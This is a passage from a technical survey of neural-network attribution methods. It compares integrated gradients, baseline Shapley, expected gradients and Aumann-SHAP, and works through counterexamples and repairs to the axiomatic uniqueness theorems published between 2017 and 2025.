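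Grouping also reduces computing time. On a 50-layer network, one sampled order took about 696 seconds when the pixels moved one at a time and 0.23 seconds with eight groups. With eight groups, the 1,024 orders used in the main comparison take about four minutes per image, compared with about five seconds for integrated gradients with 256 steps.

Schut and colleagues then ran a deletion test, which replaces pixels with baseline values in decreasing order of attribution and records the probability of the original class. A smaller area under the resulting curve means the probability falls sooner.

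| Network | Eight groups | Integrated gradients | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, clothing images | 0.057 | 0.216 | 0.537 |
| 50-layer network, photographs | 0.014 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 0.023 | 0.118 | 0.514 |

This test favors the baseline Shapley method, because deleting pixels one by one follows an edge path of the same box. The paper's own results with other baselines support this objection. On the 50-layer network, the eight-group method won all five comparisons in which the attribution and the deletion used the same baseline, but integrated gradients won 8 of the 20 in which the baselines differed. With attributions from a black baseline and deletion to white, for instance, integrated gradients scored 0.080 against 0.183. The test helps someone decide which pixels to remove, but it can't determine which division of credit is correct.

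### Expected gradients

These results also show how strongly attributions can depend on the baseline. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed, replaces the single baseline with an average over baselines drawn from a distribution such as the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x',F)\bigr].$$

The attributions now sum to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. One can estimate them by drawing a random baseline and a random $t$ for each gradient call, so averaging over baselines need not multiply the number of calls. The user has to choose a distribution of baselines instead of justifying a single one.

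Averaging integrated gradients over a distribution of baselines does not turn it into the Shapley value. The corresponding Shapley method averages the baseline Shapley attributions over the same distribution, and the two averages differ by the average of the differences for single baselines, which can cancel but generally do not.

With the function $x_1x_2^2$ and a single baseline $(x_1',x_2')$, for example, the integrated gradients attribution to $x_1$ minus the Shapley value is $-(x_1-x_1')(x_2-x_2')^2/6$. Suppose the input is $(1,1)$ and the two baseline values are drawn independently from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $1-x_1'$ is then 1 and the average of $(1-x_2')^2$ is 2, so the average difference is −1/3. With a single baseline at the mean, $(0,0)$, the difference is −1/6.

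| Method | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Baseline Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Baseline Shapley, averaged over baselines | 1 | 0 |

In this case averaging doubles the difference. It also reverses the order of the two features under integrated gradients, so averaging over baselines is not equivalent to using a single baseline at their mean. Ward and colleagues suggest that independent, uniformly distributed baselines should bring the straight-line method closer to the Shapley value. That does not hold in general, because a uniform distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 gives exactly the numbers in the table.

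### Aumann-SHAP and the division of interactions

*Aumann-SHAP* uses the continuous value to explain counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that would produce a desired output. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant, and a search program finds changes to the application that would lead to approval. The method divides the rise in the score among these changes and reports how much comes from each interaction among them.

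For two features, let $g(t_1,t_2)$ be the score when each feature has moved the fraction $t_1$ or $t_2$ of the way. The part that arises only because both have moved is

$$r(t_1,t_2) = g(t_1,t_2)-g(t_1,0)-g(0,t_2)+g(0,0).$$

At $(1,1)$ this is the whole interaction, which the Shapley value divides equally. For larger sets of features, adding and subtracting the model's values at the corners in the same way removes the effects of all smaller subsets. If the model has a Taylor series, the interaction of a set is the sum of all the terms that contain exactly the features in that set.

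*Aumann-SHAP* divides this interaction among its features using the staircase construction, with $m$ steps per feature and $r$ as the worth. The shares are equal when $m=1$. As $m$ grows, feature $i$'s share approaches the integral of $\partial r/\partial t_i$ along the diagonal, provided $r$ is continuously differentiable. The interactions and single-feature effects add up to $g-g(0)$, and in the limit each feature's total is its integrated-gradients attribution. *Aumann-SHAP* adds a breakdown of this attribution by interaction.

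The paper also reduces the computation needed for the finite game, because the worth of a coalition depends only on how many steps of each feature it contains. With three features and ten steps each, the calculation needs 1,331 grid points instead of more than a billion coalitions. It uses no gradients, so it also works for tree ensembles, although the theorem about the limit does not cover them.

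In a test on German credit data, *Aumann-SHAP* ranked the features differently from the equal split for 17 of 138 applicants. For another applicant, whose score rose by 0.657, the interaction between checking account and credit history contributed about 0.132. The equal split gave each feature 0.066, while *Aumann-SHAP* with five steps per feature gave 0.114 to checking account and 0.018 to credit history.

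Whether this is an improvement depends on the inputs between the endpoints. For a categorical feature, the paper replaces intermediate inputs with a weighted average of the outputs at the two categories. If both features were treated this way, $r$ would be a multiple of $t_1t_2$ and the division would be equal for every $m$. The division is unequal, so at least one feature was treated as a number, and the result depends on scores for intermediate values that may not describe any real applicant.

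*Aumann-SHAP* makes a stronger claim, with weaker support, about a heart-disease example. An interaction among cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram reading is worth 0.0103. The equal split gives cholesterol 0.0034 of this, while *Aumann-SHAP* gives it −0.0044. The paper calls the positive value a sign error that could misdirect treatment, but no independent measurement shows which sign is right. Both values describe cholesterol's share of one small interaction, not its total effect on the prediction or on the patient. The model is also a tree ensemble, so theory that assumes a smooth function does not apply.

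The handwriting test compares the methods on a task by changing pixels of a 1 into those of a 7 in order of attribution. *Aumann-SHAP* needed four pixels to bring the probability of a 7 to one half, and the equal split needed five. The areas under the two curves were 0.8928 and 0.8916. The test used a single pair of images and sampled attributions. A gap this small gives little reason to prefer either division.

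## The first uniqueness claims and their counterexamples, 2017–2022

Tests on trained networks have not settled whether integrated gradients or the baseline Shapley method divides credit correctly. When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, they tried to justify the method with axioms. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, which means that interchangeable features with equal baselines and equal values receive equal attributions.

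Both claims are false as stated. Lerma and Lucas (2021) refuted the second in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. A year later, Lundstrom and colleagues refuted the first and repaired it by adding an axiom.

### The argument of 2017

The 2017 paper cites Friedman's theorem on cost sharing instead of proving the first claim. It describes cost sharing as the attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero. Six years earlier, Sun and Sundararajan had only suspected that the theorem carried over to attribution, and none of their results relied on it.

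For the second step, Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and it preserves symmetry. Their example is a logistic model that depends on $x_1 + x_2$. If both features move from 0 to 1, they play the same role and should receive the same attribution.

Even if both claims were true, they would not single out integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that averages over several paths, including the Shapley–Shubik method, satisfy all the same axioms. The "path methods" of the first claim must therefore include these averages, but the second claim compares only single paths, and no axiom excludes the averages. Sundararajan and colleagues object to Shapley–Shubik on practical grounds, because it requires a lot of computation and its edge paths pass through unfamiliar inputs. Where it disagrees with integrated gradients, as on $\min(x_1,x_2)$,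 they call preferring one result "somewhat subjective".

### A lap around the square

Friedman's theorem covers costs that never fall as demand grows and cost shares that are never negative. A network's output can be lower at the input than at the baseline, and completeness then requires at least one negative attribution. Lundstrom and colleagues also point out that a network's baseline need not be zero and that its output may have kinks. A change of coordinates handles the baseline, and approximation by smooth functions handles most kinks. Allowing negative attributions is a more serious difference, because it also allows paths on which features move backwards.

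Consider the function $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, and a path that goes once anticlockwise around the unit square and then to $(1,1)$ by way of $(1,0)$. Only one feature changes on each segment, so that feature receives the whole change in $F$ on that segment.

| Stretch of the path | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | 0 | 1 |
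| (1,1) to (0,1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) to (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | −1 | 2 |

For other endpoints, the method uses the same route, stretched to fit the box between them. This is a path method, so it satisfies all four axioms, but it is not an ensemble of monotone path methods. On a monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, $x_1$ never decreases, and the derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is never negative. Every such path therefore gives $x_1$ an attribution of at least zero, and so does every average of such paths.

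Each additional lap moves another unit of attribution from $x_1$ to $x_2$, so the four axioms put no limit on the size of the attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues' own first example follows a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, which gives attributions of 1 and −1. A critic could dismiss that example because $x_2$ receives −1 even though it has the same value at both ends. The lap avoids this objection because it stays inside the box, so a feature with the same value at both ends stays constant along the path and receives zero.

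Requiring symmetry as well does not exclude paths that move backward. One counterexample with two features averages the attributions from two paths. The first path makes five anticlockwise laps around the triangle below the diagonal and then follows the diagonal to the input. The second is its mirror image, with clockwise laps around the triangle above the diagonal. The average treats interchangeable features alike, as symmetry requires. For $x_1^2x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the diagonal alone gives attributions of 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. Each lap, made on both paths, moves 1/6 of the averaged attribution from $x_1$ to $x_2$, so five laps change the attributions to −1/6 and 7/6.

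### Two related claims of 2020

Two papers from 2020 made similar claims, again by importing theorems from cost sharing. *Attribution in Scale and Space* states that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and affine scale invariance. The lap is also a counterexample to this claim if "path methods" means ensembles of monotone paths, because a method whose route is stretched to fit the box doesn't depend on units or zero points. The counterexample of Lundstrom and colleagues takes one lap and then follows the diagonal. For $x_1x_2^2$, it attributes −2/3 to $x_1$ and 5/3 to $x_2$.

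The claim does not fit the paper's own method either, which starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. For example, a dark pixel between two bright ones in an otherwise dark picture is dark under heavy blur, brighter under slight blur, and dark again in the sharp image, so the path is not monotone. If the claim covers only monotone paths, it excludes this method, and if it also covers non-monotone paths, Friedman's theorem does not support it.

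Lundstrom and colleagues also found that the paper misstates affine scale invariance. If $T$ converts a feature to new units, the converted model must change its input back to the old units before applying $F$. The converted model is therefore $F\circ T^{-1}$, but the paper prints $F\circ T$. For example, if $F(x) = x$, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, then switching to a unit half as large makes the input 2. The correctly converted model still changes by 1 between baseline and input, but the printed version changes by 4, so no complete method could satisfy the printed axiom.

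Sundararajan and Najmi make the other claim, that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Their proof writes $F$ as a difference of two non-decreasing functions and treats the attributions of each as cost shares, which must be non-negative. But linearity and affine scale invariance do not guarantee this. Lundstrom and colleagues give the one-feature rule $A = F(x') - F(x)$, which has both properties and never gives a positive attribution for a non-decreasing function.

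This gap is narrower than the one in the 2017 claim. The counterexample does not satisfy completeness, and without completeness even a rule that attributes zero to everything would satisfy all five axioms. With completeness added, the conclusion is correct for polynomials, because the cost-sharing argument with powers of sums determines their attributions without any condition on signs. The 1982 proof needed a sign condition only to extend the result from polynomials to other smooth functions, and Sundararajan and Najmi have no valid argument for that step.

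### What symmetry requires of a path

The 2017 proof of the second claim does establish something. Suppose two features both move from 0 to 1, and a monotone path leaves the line $x_1 = x_2$ at $(a,a)$, runs below it, and returns at $(b,b)$. Take the function that equals $x_1x_2$ where the product lies between $a^2$ and $b^2$, and is constant on either side. Only the stretch between the two points then counts. On that stretch $x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$, so

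$$A_1 = \int x_2\,dx_1 < \int x_1\,dx_1 = \frac{b^2-a^2}{2},$$

and completeness gives $x_2$ more than this. The function is symmetric but the attributions differ, so the path does not preserve symmetry. The two constant parts are necessary because a path could run below the line and later above it, and the two differences could cancel for $x_1x_2$ itself.

The symmetry axiom requires two features to stay equal along the whole path if they are equal at both ends. Lerma and Lucas point out that it does not constrain their path if they start or end at different values. With a zero baseline and two features, the axiom determines the path only for inputs on the line $x_1 = x_2$.

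A simple path of this kind, for positive inputs and a zero baseline, is

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i\,t^{x_i}.$$

If $x_1 = x_2$, both coordinates are equal throughout, so the method preserves symmetry. At $(1,2)$ the path is $(t, 2t^2)$, which bends. For $F = x_1x_2$ the attributions are

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac23, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 t\cdot 4t\,dt = \tfrac43,$$

whereas the straight line gives 1 to each.

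Lerma and Lucas bend the line differently, adding the term $t(t-1)D$ to each coordinate that rises and subtracting it from each that falls. Here $D$ is the squared difference between the two features at the start plus the squared difference at the end. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$, $D = 1$ and the path is $(t^2,\ t+t^2)$, which gives attributions of 7/6 and 5/6. The path is monotone only if each feature moves by at least $D$, though they say that the choice of signs keeps it monotone. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, $D = 4$ and both coordinates first fall below zero. The 2017 claim is still false despite this error, because the path $x_it^{x_i}$ is always monotone.

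Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and would not replace the straight line without justification, but the example shows how little the axiom restricts the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered a stronger version, which requires that, for a function symmetric in two features, exchanging the features' values and baselines exchange their attributions. The path $x_it^{x_i}$ also satisfies this requirement. For example, its attributions at $(2,1)$ are 4/3 and 2/3, the reverse of those at $(1,2)$. However, its attributions depend on the features' units. If the second feature's unit is twice as large, the input $(1,2)$ becomes $(1,1)$, the path becomes straight, and both attributions become 1. Affine scale invariance rules out this dependence, and a later characterization of integrated gradients uses it for that purpose.

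*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) claims symmetry preservation for a path that adapts to the model. Its proof uses the easy direction, that if two interchangeable features are equal at every point of the path, their attributions are equal. But a path that changes with $F$ does not give a path method in the sense of these theorems. The attributions of $F$, $G$ and $F+G$ may come from three different paths, so linearity is not guaranteed.

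Lerma and Lucas also corrected the 2017 statement of completeness, which assumes only that $F$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase function meets this condition and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere and so integrates to 0 instead of 1. Their version requires $F$ to be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how steeply it can change, and differentiable at almost every point of the path.

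### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity to repair the first step. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if $F$ never decreases along any monotone path from $x'$ to $x$. The lap violates the axiom because it gives $x_1$ an attribution of −1, even though $x_1x_2$ never decreases along any monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

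Their theorem covers networks that are continuously differentiable. For these, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. One direction is immediate, because a function that never falls cannot produce a negative attribution on a monotone path. The other direction reduces the problem to Friedman's theorem in four steps:

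1. Show that only the box between $x'$ and $x$ matters. If $G$ and $H$ agree there, both $G-H$ and $H-G$ are zero in the box and therefore never fall. By the new axiom, neither has a negative attribution. By linearity their attributions are opposites, so all of them are zero.
2. Shift the baseline to zero and reverse the axis of every feature that decreases, so that all features increase from zero.
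3. Add a linear function $c_1x_1+\dots+c_nx_n$ that is steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing. This is possible because a continuous gradient is bounded on the box. The new axiom makes all attributions of the sum non-negative, so Friedman's theorem applies.
4. Remove the linear function. By dummy and completeness, feature $i$ receives $c_ix_i$ for it under every method in question, so subtracting this amount leaves the same ensemble for $F$.

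For example, $-x_1x_2$ decreases from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, but $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ does not. The second function rises by 1, so each feature receives between 0 and 1 for it. Each feature receives 1 for $x_1 + x_2$, and subtracting this leaves an attribution between −1 and 0 for $-x_1x_2$. Along the diagonal, each feature receives 1/2 for the second function and −1/2 for $-x_1x_2$.

Sun and Sundararajan had published the missing condition, conditional nonnegativity, in 2011. It applies to a function that never falls as one feature rises, and it restricts only that feature's attribution. Given dummy and linearity, it is equivalent to the new axiom for Lipschitz functions, because adding a steep linear function of the other features makes the function non-decreasing in them too, without changing the first feature's attribution. Sun and Sundararajan also required their paths to be monotone. The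 2017 paper did not formally adopt either condition.

Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks by approximating the derivatives of the network $F$ from below and above. For feature $i$, they construct smooth functions $F_m$ whose derivatives with respect to $x_i$ lie below that of $F$ and approach it wherever it exists. The difference $F - F_m$ then never decreases as feature $i$ increases, so $A_i(F) \ge A_i(F_m)$. Each $A_i(F_m)$ is an average of path integrals, and these averages converge to the same average for $F$. Approximating from above gives the opposite inequality, so $A_i(F)$ equals that average. The networks may combine maximum or ReLU layers with analytic ones, and the same ensemble of paths describes the method on these networks and on smooth ones.

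This argument requires that almost every path in the ensemble spend no time on the kinks. The proof also excludes the surface of the box. Taken literally, this rules out the baseline Shapley method, whose paths stay on the edges of the box. That is probably a limitation of the proof, since the method uses only the network's outputs at the corners, which are defined for every network.

On smooth networks, the theorem admits the baseline Shapley method, because every edge path is monotone. It also admits the path of serial cost sharing, the bent path $x_it^{x_i}$, and any fixed mixture of these. For $x_1^2x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the monotone paths allow every division in which both shares lie between 0 and 1. Non-decreasing positivity thus rules out the attributions of −1 and 2, but it gives no reason to prefer the 2/3 and 1/3 of integrated gradients to equal shares, or the reverse.

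### Conductance and movement inside a network

For input features, excluding backward movement is reasonable. If raising any feature can only raise the output, a user would find it hard to make sense of a negative attribution to a feature that rose. Inside a network, however, useful paths can reverse. Split a network into a first part $H$, which turns the input into the values of a layer of neurons, and a second part $G$, which turns those values into the output, so that $F(x) = G(H(x))$. Let $h_j$ be the value of neuron $j$. As the input moves along the straight line $\gamma(t)$, part of the change due to feature $i$ passes through this neuron:

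$$C_{ij} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i-x_i')\,dt ,$$

where both derivatives refer to the point $\gamma(t)$.

Adding these amounts over all neurons in the layer gives the integrated-gradients attribution of feature $i$. Adding them over all features gives the neuron's conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced in 2018:

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dt}\,dt .$$

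Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje recognized this as a path method for $G$ whose path is $H(\gamma(t))$. Along this path, a neuron's value may rise and then fall even though the input features change steadily. This cannot happen in an ordinary first layer, where each neuron applies a nondecreasing function such as ReLU to a quantity that changes at a constant rate, but it can happen from the second layer onward.

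Suppose a single input $x$ moves from 0 to 1. One neuron has the value $h_1 = \min(2x,\,2-2x)$, which rises to 1 and returns to 0, and another has the value $h_2 = x$. Let the output be $h_1h_2$, which is 0 at both ends. The first neuron's conductance is the integral of $h_2$ with respect to $h_1$, which is $1/4$ as $h_1$ rises and $-3/4$ as it falls, for a total of $-1/2$. The second neuron's conductance is $1/2$.

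If $G$ is the function to explain and only the endpoints count, these conductances violate non-decreasing positivity. The first neuron is 0 at both endpoints, so $G$ is zero throughout the box between them, and both neurons should receive zero. But the conductances do describe what happened in the network, where the first neuron reduced the output while $h_2$ was large and exactly offset the increase due to $h_2$. A straight line between the two sets of neuron values would miss both effects. In other networks, it might also pass through combinations of values that no input produces.

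The theorem concerns methods that depend only on a function and two endpoints. Conductance also depends on the first part of the network, which determines the path, so the theorem does not count against it. Non-decreasing positivity is a sensible requirement when the user chooses the path between two inputs, but not when the network produces it.

Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance on a 152-layer image network by setting neurons to zero in order of their average conductance. In a convolutional layer, starting with the highest values quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while starting with the lowest generally preserved accuracy better than a random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. They also ranked neurons by the part of their conductance that comes from one region of an image, here one of two traffic lights. Removing the top 1% of neurons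 in this ranking moved the attributions to the other light, and the network's score for the image rose from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1% by overall conductance scattered the attributions and lowered the score to 0.939. These results suggest that conductance locates neurons that matter. They do not show that the reversals make it useful, because the tests include no comparison with a monotone path between the same neuron values.

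### The conjecture of 2022

Since the first counterexample is still a path method, Lundstrom and colleagues asked whether the 2017 claim might hold if it allowed non-monotone paths. They conjectured that, for a fixed baseline, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance if and only if it is an ensemble of path methods whose path lengths have an upper bound for each input.

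They include the bound because an average over ever longer paths can fail to exist. For $x_1x_2$, suppose the $k$th path makes $2^k$ clockwise laps around the unit square before following the diagonal, and has weight $1/2^k$, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. Each lap adds 1 to the attribution of $x_1$, so each path adds at least 1 to the weighted sum, which is therefore infinite.

The conjecture does not seem to have been settled in print. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate the theorem on monotone paths in their later paper but do not return to it. For smooth networks, though, a simple method appears to refute it. Start with integrated gradients, add

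$$E = (x_1-x_1')(x_2-x_2')\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}(x')$$

to the attribution of $x_1$, and subtract $E$ from that of $x_2$. The two changes cancel, so the method is complete. $E$ is linear in $F$, depends only on the function, and is zero if $F$ does not depend on one of the two features, so the other three axioms hold as well.

This method is not an ensemble of paths of bounded length. For a counterexample, take $F = x_1\tanh(kx_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ always lies between −1 and 1, so a path of length at most $\ell$ gives $x_1$ an attribution of at most $\ell$, and so does any average of such paths. The new method gives $x_1$ more than $k$, because $E = k$ here, and $k$ can be chosen larger than any $\ell$.

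The extra term is what remains in the limit, as $N$ grows, after $N^2$ clockwise laps around a square of side $1/N$ at the baseline. These laps have total length $4N$, which grows without bound. A further axiom could exclude such methods by requiring that a small change in the gradient of $F$ has only a small effect on the attributions. The example also doesn't settle the question for networks built only from linear layers and ReLUs, because these are linear around almost every baseline, which makes the extra term zero.

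## Uniqueness theorems for integrated gradients since 2023

By 2022, four axioms had narrowed the attribution methods for smooth networks to weighted averages over monotone paths. Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley method both belong to this family, so further axioms are needed to choose between them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies. Their results appeared as a preprint in June 2023 and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

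The theorems concern analytic functions and feed-forward networks that combine ReLUs with analytic layers. For a network, the axioms apply only where the integral along the straight line exists. Integrated gradients satisfies the axioms in the table below, with one exception for the last, so a blank marks an axiom that follows from the others in its column.

| Axiom | Single path | Proportionality | Symmetric monotonicity | Monomial rule |
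|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | | Yes | Yes | |
| Dummy | | | Yes | |
| Non-decreasing positivity | | Yes | For ReLU networks | |
| One monotone path, no averaging | Yes | | | |
| Symmetry-preserving | Yes | | | |
| Affine scale invariance | Yes | Yes | | |
| Proportionality | | Yes | | |
| Symmetric monotonicity | | | Yes | |
| Division of monomials by exponents | | | | Yes |
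| Continuity of Taylor approximations | | | | Yes |
| Functions covered | Analytic, ReLU networks | Analytic, ReLU networks | Analytic, ReLU networks | Analytic |
| Axiom the baseline Shapley method fails | One path | Proportionality | Symmetric monotonicity | Division by exponents |

### Affine scale invariance and the shape of the path

The first theorem considers only methods that use a single monotone path. Symmetry forces two features to move together only if they start at the same value and end at the same value, which is why the bent path $x_i\,t^{x_i}$ could satisfy it. Affine scale invariance closes this gap. If $T$ changes the unit or zero point of a feature and $F\circ T^{-1}$ is the correctly converted model, the axiom requires

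$$A(x,x',F) = A\bigl(T(x),\,T(x'),\,F\circ T^{-1}\bigr).$$

Suppose that every feature changes between baseline and input. Then the conversion

$$T_i(y) = \frac{y_i-x_i'}{x_i-x_i'}$$

sends the baseline to $(0,\dots,0)$ and the input to $(1,\dots,1)$. The attributions in any box therefore equal those of a converted function in the unit box, where the method has only one path to use. If that path is $c(t)$, the path in the original units is $x_i' + (x_i-x_i')\,c_i(t)$. Every path of the method is thus a stretched copy of the same curve.

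Many curves are still possible. For example, the curve $(t, t^2)$ gives $x_1$ a third of the change in $x_1x_2$ from a zero baseline, whatever the input. Symmetry rules out all but one. In the unit box, every feature runs from 0 to 1, so by the 2017 argument all features must stay equal along the path. The path is therefore the diagonal, and its stretched copies are straight lines. A feature with the same value at the baseline and the input stays constant on any monotone path, so it causes no difficulty.

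Without the restriction to a single path, the theorem's other two axioms do not uniquely determine integrated gradients. For example, averaging the attributions along the curve $(t,t^2)$ and its mirror image $(t^2,t)$ gives a method that satisfies both. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, this method attributes 0.65 to $x_1$ and 0.35 to $x_2$, instead of 2/3 and 1/3. The baseline Shapley method also satisfies both axioms and violates only the restriction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the restriction because a single path takes the least computation of any ensemble. This is a good practical reason, but it is unrelated to whether the resulting division is fair.

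Affine scale invariance is hard to object to for features such as temperature or income, but it covers only changes of unit and zero point. When the importing firm recorded the logarithm of its price, the Shapley value stayed the same but the integrated gradients attributions changed. Keeping attributions the same under that kind of change as well requires a stronger axiom, which would exclude the straight-line path that integrated gradients uses.

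### Proportionality

The second theorem applies to all attribution methods, including those that use no path. It adds proportionality to the axioms of linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. For example, $(x_1+x_2)^3$ rises from 0 to 64 between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$. The function depends only on the sum of its inputs, so proportionality requires attributions in the ratio 1 to 3. Integrated gradients satisfies this by giving 16 to $x_1$ and 48 to $x_2$. Under the baseline Shapley method, $x_1$ adds 1 if it moves first and $64-27=37$ if it moves last, so it receives the average, 19, and $x_2$ receives the remaining 45.

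With the square instead of the cube, the total is 16 and $x_1$ adds 1 or 7. Both methods give 4 to $x_1$ and 12 to $x_2$. Expanding the square produces only single-feature terms and the product $2x_1x_2$, so the 2011 theorem already guarantees that the two methods agree.

Friedman and Moulin proved the result for cost functions that never decrease as demand grows, with a baseline of zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend it to functions that can decrease, and then to ReLU networks, using the same steps as in the 2022 theorem. Affine scale invariance extends the result to other baselines.

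The dummy axiom is not on the list because the other axioms imply it. The function $x_1^2$, for example, does not depend on $x_2$, but it can be written with squares that do:

$$x_1^2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(3x_1+x_2)^2 - 2(2x_1+x_2)^2 + (x_1+x_2)^2\bigr].$$

At $(1,1)$ the three squares equal 16, 9 and 4. Rescaling the inputs makes each square a function of a plain sum, so by proportionality $x_2$ receives attributions of 4, 3 and 2. By linearity, the attribution to $x_2$ for the function $x_1^2$ is $\tfrac12(4-2\cdot 3+2)=0$.

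Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for investors than for a model's features. If a payout depends only on the total amount invested, each dollar should earn the same return. Logistic regression is a similar case in machine learning, because the predicted probability depends only on the log-odds, to which each feature adds its own amount. If the log-odds start at −2 and two features add 1 and 3, the probability rises from 0.119 to 0.881. Integrated gradients divides this increase of 0.762 into 0.190 and 0.571, the same 1 to 3 ratio as in the log-odds. The baseline Shapley method gives 0.150 and 0.612, a ratio close to 1 to 4.

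The same axiom is less attractive when features pull in opposite directions. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and two features contribute +5 and −4. The probability rises by 0.231, from 0.5 to 0.731. Proportionality and completeness then require attributions of 1.155 and −0.924, although no feature can change a probability by more than 1. The baseline Shapley values are 0.603 and −0.372. When the output is a probability, baseline Shapley values always lie between −1 and 1, because each is an average of actual changes in the output.

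### Symmetric monotonicity

The third theorem compares slopes. Suppose that $F$ is never steeper in feature $i$ than $G$ is in feature $j$, at any point of the box. Symmetric monotonicity requires that feature $i$ then receive no more per unit of change under $F$ than feature $j$ receives under $G$:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\le\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_j}\ \text{ throughout the box}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
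\frac{A_i(x,x',F)}{x_i-x_i'}\le\frac{A_j(x,x',G)}{x_j-x_j'} .$$

A feature that does not change must receive zero attribution. The features $i$ and $j$ may be different. The baseline Shapley method passes the test when $i = j$ but can fail it when $i \neq j$. Young's theorem on producer incentives uses the stronger version of the test, which allows $i \neq j$.

If two slopes are equal everywhere, the axiom applies in both directions and the attributions per unit must be equal too. This is enough to derive the division of $x_1^2x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$:

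1. The slope of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, which is also the slope of $x_2^3/3$ in $x_2$. By dummy and completeness, $x_2$ receives the whole 1/3 for $x_2^3/3$. Therefore $x_1$ receives 1/3 for $x_1x_2^2$, and $x_2$ receives the remaining 2/3.
2. The slope of $x_1^2x_2$ in $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$, which is also the slope of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_2$. Therefore $x_1$ receives 2/3 for $x_1^2x_2$, and $x_2$ receives 1/3.

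The general proof repeats this step, moving one power from an earlier feature to the last one each time, until it reaches a product whose attributions are known. Linearity extends the result to polynomials, and the inequality extends it to analytic functions by bounding each slope between the slopes of two polynomials. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or restate the axiom using small finite differences instead of derivatives.

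In the cube example, both slopes equal $3(x_1+x_2)^2$ everywhere, so the two features must receive the same amount per unit. Integrated gradients gives each feature 16 per unit, while the baseline Shapley method gives 19 to $x_1$ and 15 to $x_2$.

The case for symmetric monotonicity depends on the first step of the derivation. In $x_2^3/3$, the slope grows because $x_2$ itself grows, and there is no other feature to share the credit. In $x_1x_2^2$, the slope for $x_1$ grows only because $x_2$ does. Symmetric monotonicity treats the two cases alike because the slopes are equal at every point. A defender of the Shapley value can answer that the second function contains an interaction, which the two features should share equally because neither could produce it alone. The other axioms don't settle this disagreement. A reader has reason to accept symmetric monotonicity if they interpret an attribution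 as an accumulated slope, but not if they interpret it as the effect of switching a feature on.

### The monomial rule

The last theorem requires a method to meet two conditions. The method must divide a product of powers of the distances from the baseline in proportion to the exponents, and its attributions for a function's Taylor approximations must converge to its attribution for the function. The baseline Shapley method meets the second condition wherever the series converges at the corners of the box, but it fails the first because it divides such a product equally. For the cube at $(1,3)$, the terms $3x_1^2x_2$ and $3x_1x_2^2$ equal 9 and 27. Under proportional division, $x_1$ receives 6 from the first term and 9 from the second, which with $x_1^3 = 1$ makes 16. Under equal division, it receives 4.5 and 13.5, for a total of 19.

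The formal statement of this theorem needs correction because it omits linearity, which the paper's summary table includes. Linearity is necessary because the rule for single products does not by itself determine the attributions of a sum of products.

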